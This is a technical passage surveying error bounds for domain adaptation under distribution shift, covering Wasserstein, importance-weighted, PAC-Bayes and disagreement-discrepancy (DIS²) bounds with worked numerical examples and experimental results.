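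The Wasserstein bound does much better when source and target inputs lie close together. If source and target points alternate along a line, 0.001 apart, the Wasserstein term is 0.02 with $K = 10$, while half the HΔH-divergence is 1 for a class that can pick out any set of points.

If the labelling rule is the same in both domains and has its own Lipschitz constant $K_f$, then λ is no longer needed. The function $|h - f|$ has a constant of at most $K + K_f$, so

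$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + (K + K_f)\,W_1(D_S, D_T).$$

*Discrepancy-Based Active Learning for Domain Adaptation* (2021) uses the same assumption to remove a labelling term from an earlier Wasserstein bound. The assumption rules out labels that alternate from one point to the next. With points 0.001 apart, such labels need a $K_f$ of 1,000, which makes the bound vacuous. *Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances* (2017) also has a bound without a joint error. This bound limits how much worse the learned predictor is than the best one for the target, using only a sampling term and the Wasserstein distance between the samples.

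The sampling term shrinks slowly when there are many features. The Wasserstein distance between a sample and the distribution it was drawn from falls roughly as $n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ examples with $d$ features. Halving it takes about a thousand times as many examples for 10 features, and for BERT's 768 features no real dataset would be large enough.

Shen and colleagues argue that $K$ will not be too large, because the parts of a neural network are Lipschitz and training usually keeps the weights small. But the Lipschitz constants of successive layers multiply, so twelve layers that each stretch distances by at most a factor of 2 can together stretch them by a factor of 4,096. Making the features smaller does not tighten the bound, because if a network divides all its features by ten, $W_1$ falls tenfold but the classifier has to be ten times as steep to produce the same outputs.

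One method trains networks to reduce the Wasserstein distance between the domains' features, using a second network to estimate it. On the Amazon reviews, this method classified 82.4% correctly on average, compared with 80.7% for DANN and 77.8% without adaptation. A method that only matches the variances and covariances of the features reached 82.2%, so the result is little evidence that the Wasserstein distance in particular explains the improvement.

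The table gives the additive bounds for the same classifier, whose true target error is 0.1. In this problem, λ and the quantities that replace it are 0, except in the Wasserstein row.

| Bound | Term for the difference between domains | Bound on target error | Unknown without target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-David and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.6 | λ |
| Mansour and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.6 | Best target error, and disagreement between the best classifiers |
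| Zhang and colleagues, classification error | 0.5 | 0.6 | λ |
| Acuna and colleagues, KL | 0.5 | 0.6 | λ |
| Wang and Mao, KL | 1.18 | 1.28 | λ |
| Disparity with localisation, $r < 0.4$ | 0 | 0.1 | $\lambda_r$ |
| Shen and colleagues, ramp with $K = 1$ | 1 | Above 1 | λ |

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting changes the source error itself instead of adding a penalty to it. Let $p_S$ and $p_T$ be the densities of the inputs, and give each source example the weight $w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x)$. Under covariate shift, both domains have the same labelling rule $f$, and

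$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\bigl[w(x)\,|h(x) - f(x)|\bigr] = \int p_S(x)\,\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,|h(x) - f(x)|\,dx = \int p_T(x)\,|h(x) - f(x)|\,dx = \varepsilon_T(h).$$

The weighted source error equals the target error, without a divergence term or λ. The second step cancels $p_S(x)$, which requires the source density to be positive wherever the target density is.

A sample gives an estimate of this average, and the weights make it less reliable. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, apply Hoeffding's inequality to losses that now range from 0 to the largest density ratio, $M$. For a single classifier fixed in advance and $m$ labelled source examples, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

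$$\bigl|\varepsilon_T(h) - \hat\varepsilon_w(h)\bigr| \le M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $\hat\varepsilon_w$ is the weighted training error. This is the ordinary single-distribution guarantee multiplied by $M$.

For example, suppose a classifier's only input is whether a review mentions a warranty. Half of the target reviews do, but only 1% of the source reviews. A source review that mentions one gets a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and any other gets 0.5/0.99, or about 0.51. A classifier that is wrong on every warranty review and no others has a source error of 0.01. Its weighted error is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, which equals its target error. But with 1,600 source reviews, only about 16 mention a warranty, and they carry half of the total weight. At $\delta = 0.05$, weighting raises the sampling term from 0.034 to 1.70.

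Cortes and colleagues also prove a bound that uses the average squared weight, $d_2 = \mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$, and is less sensitive to one extreme value:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \hat\varepsilon_w(h) + \frac{2M\log(1/\delta)}{3m} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,d_2\log(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

| Share of source reviews that mention a warranty | Largest weight | Sampling term from the largest weight | Sampling term from the average squared weight |
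|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.034 | 0.062 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 50 | 1.70 | 0.37 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 17 | 1.59 |

In the last row, the bound is loose and there is also a real risk of choosing a bad classifier. When only 0.1% of source reviews mention a warranty, there is a 20% chance that none of the 1,600 training reviews does. The weighted training error then contains no information about half of the target, so a classifier can get every warranty review wrong and still have a weighted training error of zero.

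Continuous inputs can be worse, because the density ratio often has no upper limit. For normal distributions with the same mean, the average squared weight is finite only if the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's. Cortes and colleagues trained linear classifiers with importance weights on mixtures of normal distributions. When the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's, the error fell fairly quickly as examples were added. When it was 0.3 times the target's, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 examples. They prove a guarantee for unbounded weights when $d_2$ is finite, but the bound tightens more slowly with the sample size $m$, as $m^{-3/8}$ instead of $m^{-1/2}$.

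These results assume that the weights are known, but the retailer has to estimate them from unlabelled reviews, which adds another error. The retailer also has to assume covariate shift without verifying it. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues point out that when there are far more possible inputs than examples, the same input will rarely appear in both samples, so any labels are consistent with the assumption.

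In the threshold problem, importance weighting fails because the source does not overlap with all of the target. The weight is 0 for source inputs below 0.5 and 1 for those above, but there are no source inputs above 1, where half of the target lies. The usual classifier has a weighted source error of 0.1, and that figure would not change if the classifier were wrong on every target input above 1. Without a further assumption, the bound must add 0.5 for that half of the target, which makes it 0.6 again.

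Where the domains do overlap, one compromise is to weight each example by $w^\alpha$, rescaled to average 1, with $\alpha$ between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting). *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kepplinger and Vidyashankar, 2026) gives bounds for this and related schemes. In the warranty example, when warranty reviews make up 1% of the source, full weighting makes the 1,600 reviews about as informative as 63 equally weighted ones. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they are about as informative as 960, but warranty reviews then make up only 9% of the weighted sample, far from the 50% in the target.

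Kepplinger and Vidyashankar give bounds with separate terms for this remaining difference, the effective sample size, errors in the estimated weights and conditional shift. Instead of covariate shift, they assume that the true target lies within a chosen distance of both the source and a hypothetical domain with the target's inputs and the source's labelling rule. The distance needed depends on the target labels, so the retailer has to choose a distance without being able to check that it is large enough.

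## What values do the bounds take for real classifiers?

For real classifiers, most bounds are vacuous or impossible to compute. PAC-Bayes bounds give the lowest values, but they apply to randomly drawn classifiers instead of a fixed one. Some are well below 1, but those that need no target labels assume covariate shift. In three of six recent tests on real data, the target error was usually higher than the computed bound.

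### The Amazon review experiment

Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on reviews from five Amazon departments: clothing, books, DVDs, kitchenware and electronics. The target was always clothing. They counted reviews with one or two stars as negative and four or five as positive, and discarded the rest. Each department had 1,600 labelled reviews and between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled ones.

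With sample sizes fixed, source departments at a larger proxy distance from clothing gave a higher error on clothing. This is weak evidence that the proxy distance predicts error, because one target and at most four sources allow few comparisons.

Ben-David and colleagues thought they had far too little data for the full bound, so they plotted a simplified version that left out λ, most constants and logarithms, and the sampling error of the divergence. Even this version is vacuous. With 1,600 labelled DVD reviews and no labelled clothing reviews, it comes to about 1.7, of which 1.0 comes from the richness of the hypothesis class and 0.7 from the divergence.

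The full bound is far higher. With $d = 1{,}601$, $\delta = 0.05$ and 5,500 unlabelled reviews per department, the sampling term in Theorem 2 is about 9.3. Replacing the true source error with the training error adds 1.3, so the bound would be at least 10.6 even if the classifier made no training errors and the two samples looked identical. The sampling term falls below 1 at about 727,000 reviews per department and reaches 0.1 near 98 million.

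### A survey of 25 bounds

The later bounds might have done better, but hardly anyone had checked. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2022) surveyed 25 published bounds, including most of those described so far, to see whether any could serve as a guarantee for a neural network. None of the original papers gave a value for its whole bound, though some gave values for individual terms, generally for models simpler than neural networks.

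Breitholtz and Johansson looked for bounds computable from the available data under covariate shift and overlap, which means that the source covers the whole target. Even under these assumptions, 22 of the 25 bounds contain a term that depends on target labels, usually λ or a variant of it. Many also require a search over every classifier in the class, which nobody can do exactly for a neural network.

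Three bounds remained. Two of them, including the importance-weighting bound of Cortes and colleagues, use measures of the class's richness that are intractable for neural networks. Replacing those measures with the VC dimension would make the bounds vacuous, because the VC dimension of common networks grows at least in proportion to the number of weights times the number of layers. The third was a PAC-Bayes bound, and Breitholtz and Johansson rebuilt the other two in the same form.

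Breitholtz (2025), in *Adaptation under Distributional Shifts in Centralized and Federated settings*, writes that domain adaptation theory often relies on implausible assumptions or on quantities that cannot be determined from the observed data.

### How PAC-Bayes bounds work

A VC bound must hold for every classifier that training could have produced. A PAC-Bayes bound depends instead on how far training moved from a starting point, called the prior $\pi$. The prior is a distribution over network weights, chosen beforehand, and it must not depend on the examples used to evaluate the bound. The bound applies to a random classifier, which draws its weights afresh from a second distribution, the posterior $\rho$.

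Let $\varepsilon(\rho)$ be the average error of classifiers drawn from $\rho$, and $\hat\varepsilon(\rho)$ their average error on $m$ examples. For a single domain, Breitholtz and Johansson use a bound by David McAllester. For any constant $c$ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every posterior at once:

$$\varepsilon(\rho) \le \frac{1}{c}\,\hat\varepsilon(\rho) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2c(1-c)\,m}.$$

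The KL divergence takes the place of the VC dimension. For networks, both distributions are usually normal, with the same standard deviation $s$ for every network weight. If they are centred on the weight vectors $\theta_\pi$ and $\theta_\rho$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) = \frac{\|\theta_\rho - \theta_\pi\|^2}{2s^2}.$$

Suppose a network has a million weights, $s$ is 0.03, and $m$ is 50,000. If training moves a typical weight by 0.01, the KL divergence is about 55,600, and the last term of the bound is at least 2.2 for any $c$. If training moves a typical weight by 0.001, the KL divergence is about 556, and with a training error of 0.05 and $c = 0.75$, the bound is about 0.10. Raising $s$ would also shrink the KL divergence, but the drawn networks would differ more from the trained one and probably make more errors.

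The bound is therefore useful only if the prior is already close to the trained network. A prior centred on random initial weights is not, because training leaves those weights far behind within a few passes through the data. Breitholtz and Johansson solved this with a data-dependent prior, following a procedure that Dziugaite and colleagues had developed for a single domain:

1. Split the labelled source examples at random into part A and part B.
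2. Train a randomly initialised network on part A for one pass. Its weights become the centre of the prior.
3. Continue training the same network on parts A and B together, here for five passes. Its weights become the centre of the posterior.
4. Give both distributions the same standard deviation.
5. Evaluate the bound on part B alone, with $m$ equal to the size of part B.

The prior depends only on part A, so it is independent of the examples in part B. The posterior may depend on both parts, because the inequality holds for all posteriors simultaneously. Enlarging part A brings the prior closer to the posterior but leaves fewer examples for evaluating the bound. In the experiments, using some data for the prior gave lower bounds than using none, but the bounds rose again when part A became too large.

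### Four ways to account for the change of domain

McAllester's bound covers only one domain, so each of the four bounds adds something for the difference between source and target.

The importance-weighted bound weights each source example by its density ratio. Weighted losses can reach the largest ratio, $M$, but McAllester's bound needs losses between 0 and 1. Dividing the losses by $M$, applying the bound and multiplying by $M$ again gives

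$$\varepsilon_T(\rho) \le \frac{1}{c}\,\hat\varepsilon_w(\rho) + M\,\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2c(1-c)\,m},$$

where $\hat\varepsilon_w(\rho)$ is the average weighted error on the source examples. The change of domain thus multiplies the sampling term. If $M$ is 11 in the example with a KL divergence of 556, that term rises from 0.03 to 0.33.

Two bounds by Germain and colleagues compare pairs of classifiers drawn independently from $\rho$. With only two labels, exactly one classifier of a pair is wrong whenever the two disagree. If $d(\rho)$ is the probability that they disagree and $e(\rho)$ the probability that both are wrong, then

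$$\varepsilon(\rho) = \tfrac12\, d(\rho) + e(\rho).$$

Estimating the disagreement requires no labels, so only the shared errors are unknown on the target. The additive bound compares both quantities across the domains. Without its sampling terms, it is

$$\varepsilon_T(\rho) \le \varepsilon_S(\rho) + \tfrac12\,|d_T(\rho) - d_S(\rho)| + |e_T(\rho) - e_S(\rho)|.$$

Its last term depends on target labels. The multiplicative bound avoids them by assuming covariate shift and overlap, under which $e_T(\rho)$ can be at most $M$ times $e_S(\rho)$:

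$$\varepsilon_T(\rho) \le \tfrac12\, d_T(\rho) + M\,e_S(\rho).$$

With $M = 11$, shared errors on 2% of source inputs add 0.22 to this bound, even if those inputs are rare in the target. The importance-weighted bound is tighter because it multiplies each error by that input's density ratio instead of by $M$.

The last of the four bounds adds the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the domains, which is the largest difference between the source and target averages of any function in a chosen family of smooth functions. The bound requires covariate shift and assumes that the classifier's expected loss at each input behaves like a function in that family. It does not strictly need overlap.

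### Results on digits and X-rays

Breitholtz and Johansson built two tasks in which covariate shift and overlap hold by design. In one, a network had to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The images came from MNIST and MNIST-M, which blends the same digits with patches of colour photographs. MNIST-M supplied one twelfth of the zeros in the source, two twelfths of the ones, and so on up to ten twelfths of the nines. The remaining images formed the target. MNIST-M images are therefore eleven times as common among the target's zeros as among the source's, which makes $M$ about 11.

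In the other task, a network had to recognise chest X-rays with no abnormal finding. The source combined the CheXpert collection with 20% of the ChestX-ray14 collection, and the target was the rest of ChestX-ray14. The source had about 246,000 images and the target about 90,000. $M$ was again about 11.

The experiments trained three networks for each task: a small convolutional network called LeNet-5, a fully connected network, and the much larger ResNet50. Without data-dependent priors, all four bounds were vacuous on both tasks. Using these priors lowered the bounds sharply and made some of them informative.

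| Bound | Needs target labels | Main reason for its size |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Yes | KL divergence late in training; the difference in shared errors can dominate earlier |
| Importance-weighted | No | KL divergence, multiplied by $M$ |
| Multiplicative | No | Shared source errors and KL divergence, both multiplied by $M$ |
| MMD | No | The discrepancy between the domains' images |

The additive bound was the tightest on both tasks, but Breitholtz and Johansson needed the target labels to compute it. The importance-weighted bound was nearly as tight, and was the tightest of those that need no target labels. The MMD bound started high because its discrepancy term depends only on the images, so training the classifier cannot reduce it.

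These conditions are very favourable, especially in the X-ray task. The CheXpert images have weight 0 because none of them occur in the target, so the weighted error depends only on the source's ChestX-ray14 images, about 22,400 labelled examples from the target distribution. Anyone who kept those images out of training could use them to measure a finished classifier's target error to within 0.01, by Hoeffding's inequality.

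The computed values are also estimates of the bounds, because Breitholtz and Johansson treated the importance weights as known exactly and estimated averages over the posterior from five pairs of networks. A strict guarantee would have to allow for an unrepresentative sample of networks, and for ten networks Hoeffding's inequality would add 0.43.

They also tested whether the bounds could show when to stop training. The bounds and the target error reached their lowest values at different points in training, because the KL divergence grows as training moves the network away from the prior. The mismatch was smaller for the larger networks.

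The results for choosing between networks were more encouraging. The bounds were consistently lower for the architectures that performed well on the target domain, although Breitholtz and Johansson consider three architectures too few to draw a firm conclusion. When they gave ResNet50 larger X-ray images, its target error seemed to fall, but the bounds did not consistently do so.

A possible remedy for the growing KL divergence is to train the posterior to minimise the bound itself, which is valid because the bound holds for every posterior at once. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this approach, which has given non-vacuous bounds for networks on a single domain. With the additive bound, however, the difference in shared errors still could not be measured during training without target labels.

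### Estimated weights on real data

A harder test is to estimate the importance weights and let the domains differ as they do in practice. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (Enabe and Provasi, 2026) does this for six pairs of domains. In five, the classifier is trained on data from one US state and predicts people's incomes in another. In the sixth, it predicts the outcomes of a bank's marketing calls made later than those in the training data.

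They trained one network to estimate the density ratio and another to make predictions. To keep the KL divergence small, they randomised only the last layer of the second network and froze the rest. They also capped the importance weights at 5, which limits the multiplier of the sampling term. With $\delta = 0.05$, the median bound over the six pairs was 0.298, so the values were far from vacuous.

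They then compared each bound with the error on labelled target data, in ten runs per pair.

| Source and target | Change in the share of positive labels | Runs in which the bound held |
|---|---|---|
| New York to Vermont | Little or none | 100% |
| Texas to Wyoming | Little or none | 100% |
| California to New York | Little or none | 100% |
| Florida to Alaska | 0.06 | 40% |
| California to South Dakota | 0.14 | 30% |
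| Bank marketing, earlier to later | 0.42 | 0% |

The bound held at a median rate of 70%, below the 90% that Enabe and Provasi had set as their standard. They attribute the failures to label shift, because the bound held less often where the class frequencies changed more. In the bank data, the share of positive labels rose from 8.7% to 50.6%. If this shift changes the probability of a label given the input, the covariate shift assumption fails, and the weighted source error no longer equals the target error.

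The pattern fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. Class frequencies can also change under pure covariate shift, when inputs that usually have positive labels become more common. Capping the weights could contribute too, because it reduces the influence of the inputs most under-represented in the source. If the classifier does badly on those inputs, the weighted error will be too low.

A second version of the bound, designed to hold at every sample size at once, is wider and held more often. It held in 77% of the combinations of run and sample size that Enabe and Provasi tested for California to South Dakota, but in only 2.5% of those for the bank data.

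A bound that allows for conditional shift would address the failure directly. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) criticises earlier bounds of this type for containing terms that cannot be estimated, and proposes a bound that can be estimated. The retailer still could not measure conditional shift, because it has no kitchenware labels.

### More than two classes

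The bounds by Germain and colleagues apply only to two classes. With three or more, both classifiers of a pair can be wrong and still disagree, so the formula for $\varepsilon(\rho)$ no longer holds. Sicilia, Atwell and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners*, gave the first PAC-Bayes adaptation bound for any number of classes:

$$\varepsilon_T(\rho) \le \hat\varepsilon_S(\rho) + \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \rho}\bigl[\hat d_h\bigr] + \hat\lambda + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) + \ln(2\sqrt{m'}) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m'}}.$$

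Here $m'$ is the number of target examples. The term $\hat d_h$ is the disparity discrepancy between the two samples, taken here as an absolute difference, and $\hat\lambda$ is the joint error on those samples.

The bound needs only one sampling term, the square root. The triangle inequality, applied to the samples as in the Ben-David proof, bounds the error on the target sample by the other three terms. The square root then accounts for the difference between the error on that sample and the error on the whole target domain. With 5,500 target reviews, $\delta = 0.05$ and a KL divergence of 1,000, this term is 0.30, compared with 9.3 for the sampling term in Theorem 2.

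Sicilia and colleagues used the target labels to compute the joint error on the samples, $\hat\lambda$, and found that it was often close to 0. For a network this is weak evidence that the domains are compatible, because a class flexible enough to memorise both samples always has a $\hat\lambda$ of 0. Such a class would also contain a classifier that agrees with $h$ on every source example and disagrees with it on every target example, so $\hat d_h$ would be 1 and the bound would be vacuous.

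Computing the average of $\hat d_h$ takes a lot of computation, because each classifier drawn from $\rho$ requires training another network to disagree with it. Even 100 draws would leave a sampling error of up to 0.14 at $\delta = 0.05$. Sicilia and colleagues therefore proved a version of the bound that uses a single network at the centre of $\rho$. This version adds a term equal to the difference between that network's error and the average error of the drawn networks, summed over the two samples. The term averaged 0.007 in more than 4,000 experiments, but measuring it requires target labels.

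They also tested the divergence as a predictor on more than 12,000 models for images and text. The table gives rank correlations between the estimated divergence and the absolute difference between a model's source and target errors. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two quantities rank the models in the same order.

| Data | One divergence for the whole class | Divergence for the trained classifier |
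|---|---|---|
| All data | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Digits | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Relations between sentences | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Objects in photographs and drawings | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Amazon reviews | −0.05 | 0.41 |

The divergence was more predictive in most groups when the trained classifier was held fixed, especially on the Amazon reviews, where the divergence for the whole class had no predictive value. Both measures did better than a general-purpose test for distribution shift, which had a correlation of 0.29 over all the data. The correlations over all the data may partly reflect differences between the groups, so they are less useful for comparing models on one kind of data.

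### How much data an adaptive network needs

The KL divergence also shows how much data a particular trained network needs for its guarantee. Sicilia and colleagues found that when DANN was trained on digit images, the solutions with a small joint error tended to have a large KL divergence, and DANN reduced the divergence between the domains less in those solutions. They conclude that DANN may need a lot of data, and recommend using many unlabelled examples.

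Vural and Karaca (2025), in *A Unified Analysis of Generalization and Sample Complexity for Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation*, analysed networks that align the domains by reducing the MMD or by adversarial training, with few or no target labels. For both methods, the number of examples sufficient for their guarantee grows with the square of the network's width and the square of its depth. This applies to labelled source examples and to the total from each domain. Going from 4 layers to 12 at the same width therefore multiplies the sufficient number of examples by nine.

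These numbers are upper limits on how many examples are needed, so a large network may still adapt well with far fewer. The analysis also implies that, when there are few labelled target examples, the weight on the target loss should grow in proportion to the square root of their number. For example, going from 25 labelled kitchenware reviews to 100 would double the weight.

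## Can a useful guarantee be given for one trained classifier?

Researchers can compute a useful bound for one trained classifier, including a deep network, but only by assuming something about the target labels that is almost equivalent to the bound. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) introduces the main method, DIS². On networks trained without domain-adversarial methods, the DIS² bound held in 98.9% of tests and was about 15 percentage points above the true error on average.

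### Why a bound for every pair is too pessimistic

The HΔH-divergence covers every pair of classifiers in the class, including pairs that no sensible training method would produce. Zhang and colleagues fixed the trained classifier and searched only over its partner, but their bound still contains λ and sampling terms for the whole class. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that the partner that matters is the correct labelling rule, which is also fixed and was not chosen to make this classifier fail.

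Rosenfeld and Garg illustrate this with linear classifiers that separate circles from squares in the plane. A straight line also separates all the source points from all the target points, so the divergence is as large as possible and the Ben-David bound is vacuous for every classifier. But if the trained classifier leaves the widest possible margin between circles and squares, any line that agrees with it on the source disagrees with it on about half of the target at most. A bound of about 0.5 is then reasonable. Every target prediction could still be wrong if the true boundary were contorted, but they consider this unlikely in practice. If the trained classifier is badly placed, a straight line can agree with it on the whole source and disagree on the whole target, and the bound should be 1.

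### Deriving the bound

Let $\hat h$ be the trained classifier and $y^*$ the correct labelling rule, which the derivation takes to be the same in both domains. The disagreement discrepancy between two classifiers is how much more often they disagree on the target than on the source:

$$\Delta(h, h') = \varepsilon_T(h, h') - \varepsilon_S(h, h').$$

A classifier's error is its rate of disagreement with the correct labels, so

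$$\varepsilon_T(\hat h) = \varepsilon_S(\hat h) + \Delta(\hat h, y^*).$$

This is an exact identity, but the retailer cannot compute $\Delta(\hat h, y^*)$ without target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg replace $y^*$ with a critic $h'$, which is a second classifier trained to agree with $\hat h$ on source examples and disagree with it on target examples. The critic is linear. Its inputs are either the trained network's features or its logits, which are the scores that the network gives to each class. They then assume that

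$$\Delta(\hat h, y^*) \le \Delta(\hat h, h').$$

In other words, the error gap between the domains is no larger than it would be if the critic's labels were the correct ones. Under this assumption, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\varepsilon_T(\hat h) \le \hat\varepsilon_S(\hat h) + \hat\Delta(\hat h, h') + \sqrt{\Bigl(\frac{2}{n_S} + \frac{1}{2n_T}\Bigr)\log\frac{1}{\delta}},$$

where $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of source and target examples kept out of training, and the hats on $\varepsilon_S$ and $\Delta$ mark values measured on those examples.

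In the proof, the first two terms on the right become a sum with one number per example. A source example contributes $1/n_S$ if the critic makes the same mistake as $\hat h$, $-1/n_S$ if the critic disagrees with a correct prediction, and 0 otherwise. A target example contributes $1/n_T$ if the critic and $\hat h$ disagree, and 0 otherwise. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far this sum can fall below its expected value. When the samples are of equal size, the source numbers have twice the range of the target numbers, so the source fraction under the root is four times the target fraction.

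The sampling term is small because it covers a single pair of classifiers. At $\delta = 0.05$, with 1,600 labelled book reviews and 5,500 unlabelled kitchenware reviews kept out of training, it is 0.063, compared with about 9.3 in Theorem 2.

### What the assumption replaces

DIS² has no λ because the assumption about the critic takes its place. Substituting the identity into that assumption gives $\varepsilon_T(\hat h) \le \varepsilon_S(\hat h) + \Delta(\hat h, h')$, which is the bound without its sampling term. Rosenfeld and Garg say that the assumption and the bound are equivalent up to sampling error. The theorem therefore justifies going from samples to distributions, but it relies entirely on the assumption to ensure that the target labels are benign.

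The assumption fails in David and colleagues' example with alternating points. The classifier that labels everything 0 misclassifies every target point, but no threshold critic has a discrepancy above 0.002, so the bound is at most 0.002 plus the sampling term.

Rosenfeld and Garg argue that real labels are rarely like this. They cite earlier evidence that simple classifiers on a deep network's features can be accurate even under large shifts. If so, there should usually be a linear critic whose disagreement with the classifier increases from source to target data by at least as much as the true labels' disagreement does.

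Anyone who later obtains target labels can check the assumption, but the retailer could not do so before installing the classifier. If the measured target error is so far below the bound that sampling error cannot plausibly explain the gap, the assumption must have held. Rosenfeld and Garg ran this check with a one-in-a-million chance of error, on shifts with at least 500 target examples and networks trained without domain-adversarial methods. It confirmed the assumption for 55.7% of shifts with critics on features and 25.7% with critics on logits, and was inconclusive for the rest.

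### The test on image benchmarks

Rosenfeld and Garg tested DIS² on 11 image benchmarks. The shifts included tumour images from new hospitals, satellite photographs from later years, and sketches instead of photographs. The networks were pre-trained on ImageNet for six benchmarks but not for the other five, in four cases because the benchmark itself consists of ImageNet photographs. Some networks were trained only on source data, while others also used unlabelled target images, with or without a domain-adversarial method (DANN or its conditional version, CDAN).

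The comparison included four methods that estimate target error from the network's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its chosen class. Average confidence uses the mean confidence on target examples as the estimated accuracy. Difference of confidences adds the drop in mean confidence between the domains to the source error. Average thresholded confidence sets a cut-off so that the share of source examples with confidence below it equals the source error, then uses the share of target examples below it as the estimated target error. Confidence optimal transport measures how far the predicted probabilities on the target are from the distribution of source labels.

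In the table, the mean error is the average absolute difference between a method's value and the true target error. Coverage is the share of tests in which the true target error was no higher than the method's value. With $\delta = 0.01$, DIS² should have coverage of at least 99%.

| Method | Mean error, other training | Coverage, other training | Mean error, domain-adversarial | Coverage, domain-adversarial |
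|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.106 | 12.2% | 0.108 | 1.7% |
| Difference of confidences | 0.105 | 16.7% | 0.109 | 1.7% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.067 | 30.0% | 0.084 | 18.3% |
| Confidence optimal transport | 0.069 | 25.6% | 0.081 | 18.3% |
| DIS², features | 0.281 | 100% | 0.192 | 100% |
| DIS², logits | 0.150 | 98.9% | 0.094 | 75.0% |
| DIS², logits, no sampling term | 0.083 | 75.6% | 0.064 | 41.7% |

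The four confidence methods give estimates, so they need not cover the true error every time. But an estimate that is too high as often as it is too low would have a coverage of about 50%, and all four are well below that. They usually underestimate the network's error, and Rosenfeld and Garg found that the gap grew as the true error rose.

A critic on features has many more inputs than one on logits, so it can usually reach a larger discrepancy, which makes the bound safer but looser. Small samples also loosen the bound. Some of the ImageNet shifts had only 68 target examples, which makes the sampling term at least 0.18.

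Adding a constant to the confidence methods' estimates makes them more competitive. Rosenfeld and Garg used the other benchmarks to find the constant that would give a chosen coverage. With a target of 95%, average thresholded confidence reached 94.4% coverage on networks trained without domain-adversarial methods, with the same mean error as DIS² on logits. But when the corrected estimate was too low, it fell short by 8.8 percentage points on average, compared with 0.1 for DIS².

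DIS² without its sampling term is a good predictor but no longer a guarantee. Its mean error on domain-adversarial networks was the lowest in the table.

### Why domain-adversarial features break it

Coverage of the logit version fell to 75% on domain-adversarial networks, as Rosenfeld and Garg had reason to expect. Any critic can serve as a domain classifier that labels an input "target" if the critic disagrees with $\hat h$ and "source" if it agrees. With equal numbers of source and target inputs, this classifier's accuracy is $(1 + \Delta(\hat h, h'))/2$. A critic with a discrepancy of 0.6, for example, identifies the domain correctly 80% of the time. Domain-adversarial training makes it hard to tell the domains apart using the features, so it keeps the discrepancy of every such critic small, whether or not the target predictions are correct.

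The counterexample by Zhao and colleagues is the extreme case. The harmful feature map gives both domains the same distribution of features, so every critic on those features has a discrepancy of 0. For the classifier with no source error, the bound equals the sampling term, but the target error is 1.

In the experiments, the failures were milder. When the logit version was too low on these networks, it was off by an average of 5.3 percentage points. The feature version never failed, but its mean error was 0.19.

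### A flaw in the search for the critic

A poorly trained critic has a smaller discrepancy than the best one, which lowers the bound and may make it invalid. Training cannot maximise the discrepancy directly, because a count of disagreements does not change smoothly with the critic's weights. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore minimise a smooth loss instead. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with more than two classes, minimising this loss can produce a critic that does not maximise the discrepancy, even with unlimited data and no restriction on the critic.

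Let $p_S$ and $p_T$ be the densities of an input in the two domains. The largest discrepancy comes from a critic that disagrees with $\hat h$ wherever $p_T$ is greater than $p_S$, and agrees elsewhere. The loss by Rosenfeld and Garg has two parts. On source examples, it is the usual cross-entropy, which rewards agreement. On target examples, it is

$$\log\bigl(1 + e^{\,s_{\hat y} - \bar s}\bigr),$$

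where $s_{\hat y}$ is the critic's score for the label chosen by $\hat h$, and $\bar s$ is the average of its other scores.

Suppose there are $K$ classes and the critic currently gives all of them the same score. The source part then pushes $s_{\hat y}$ up with a strength of $p_S(K-1)/K$, and the target part pushes it down with a strength of $p_T/2$. The critic therefore ends up agreeing with $\hat h$ whenever

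$$\frac{p_S}{p_T} > \frac{K}{2K-2}.$$

The cut-off is 1 for two classes, which is correct, but 0.56 for ten. Suppose there are ten classes and a region contains 30% of the source and 50% of the target, spread evenly. The source-to-target ratio is 0.6, so the critic agrees with $\hat h$ there, even though disagreeing would have added 0.2 to the discrepancy.

Marchant and colleagues replace the target part with $-\log(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability the critic assigns to the label $\hat h$ chooses. The total loss is then smallest at $q = p_S/(p_S + p_T)$, which is below 1/2 exactly when the critic should disagree. They conclude that the new loss leads to the best critic for any number of classes.

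Their proof of this treats a probability below 1/2 as disagreement, which is correct only for two classes. In the region just described, the best $q$ is 0.375. If the critic divides the remaining 0.625 evenly among the other nine classes, each gets about 0.07, so the critic still chooses the same label as $\hat h$. The loss does not depend on how the critic divides the remainder, so minimising it does not guarantee disagreement. This does not affect the proof that the original loss is inconsistent.

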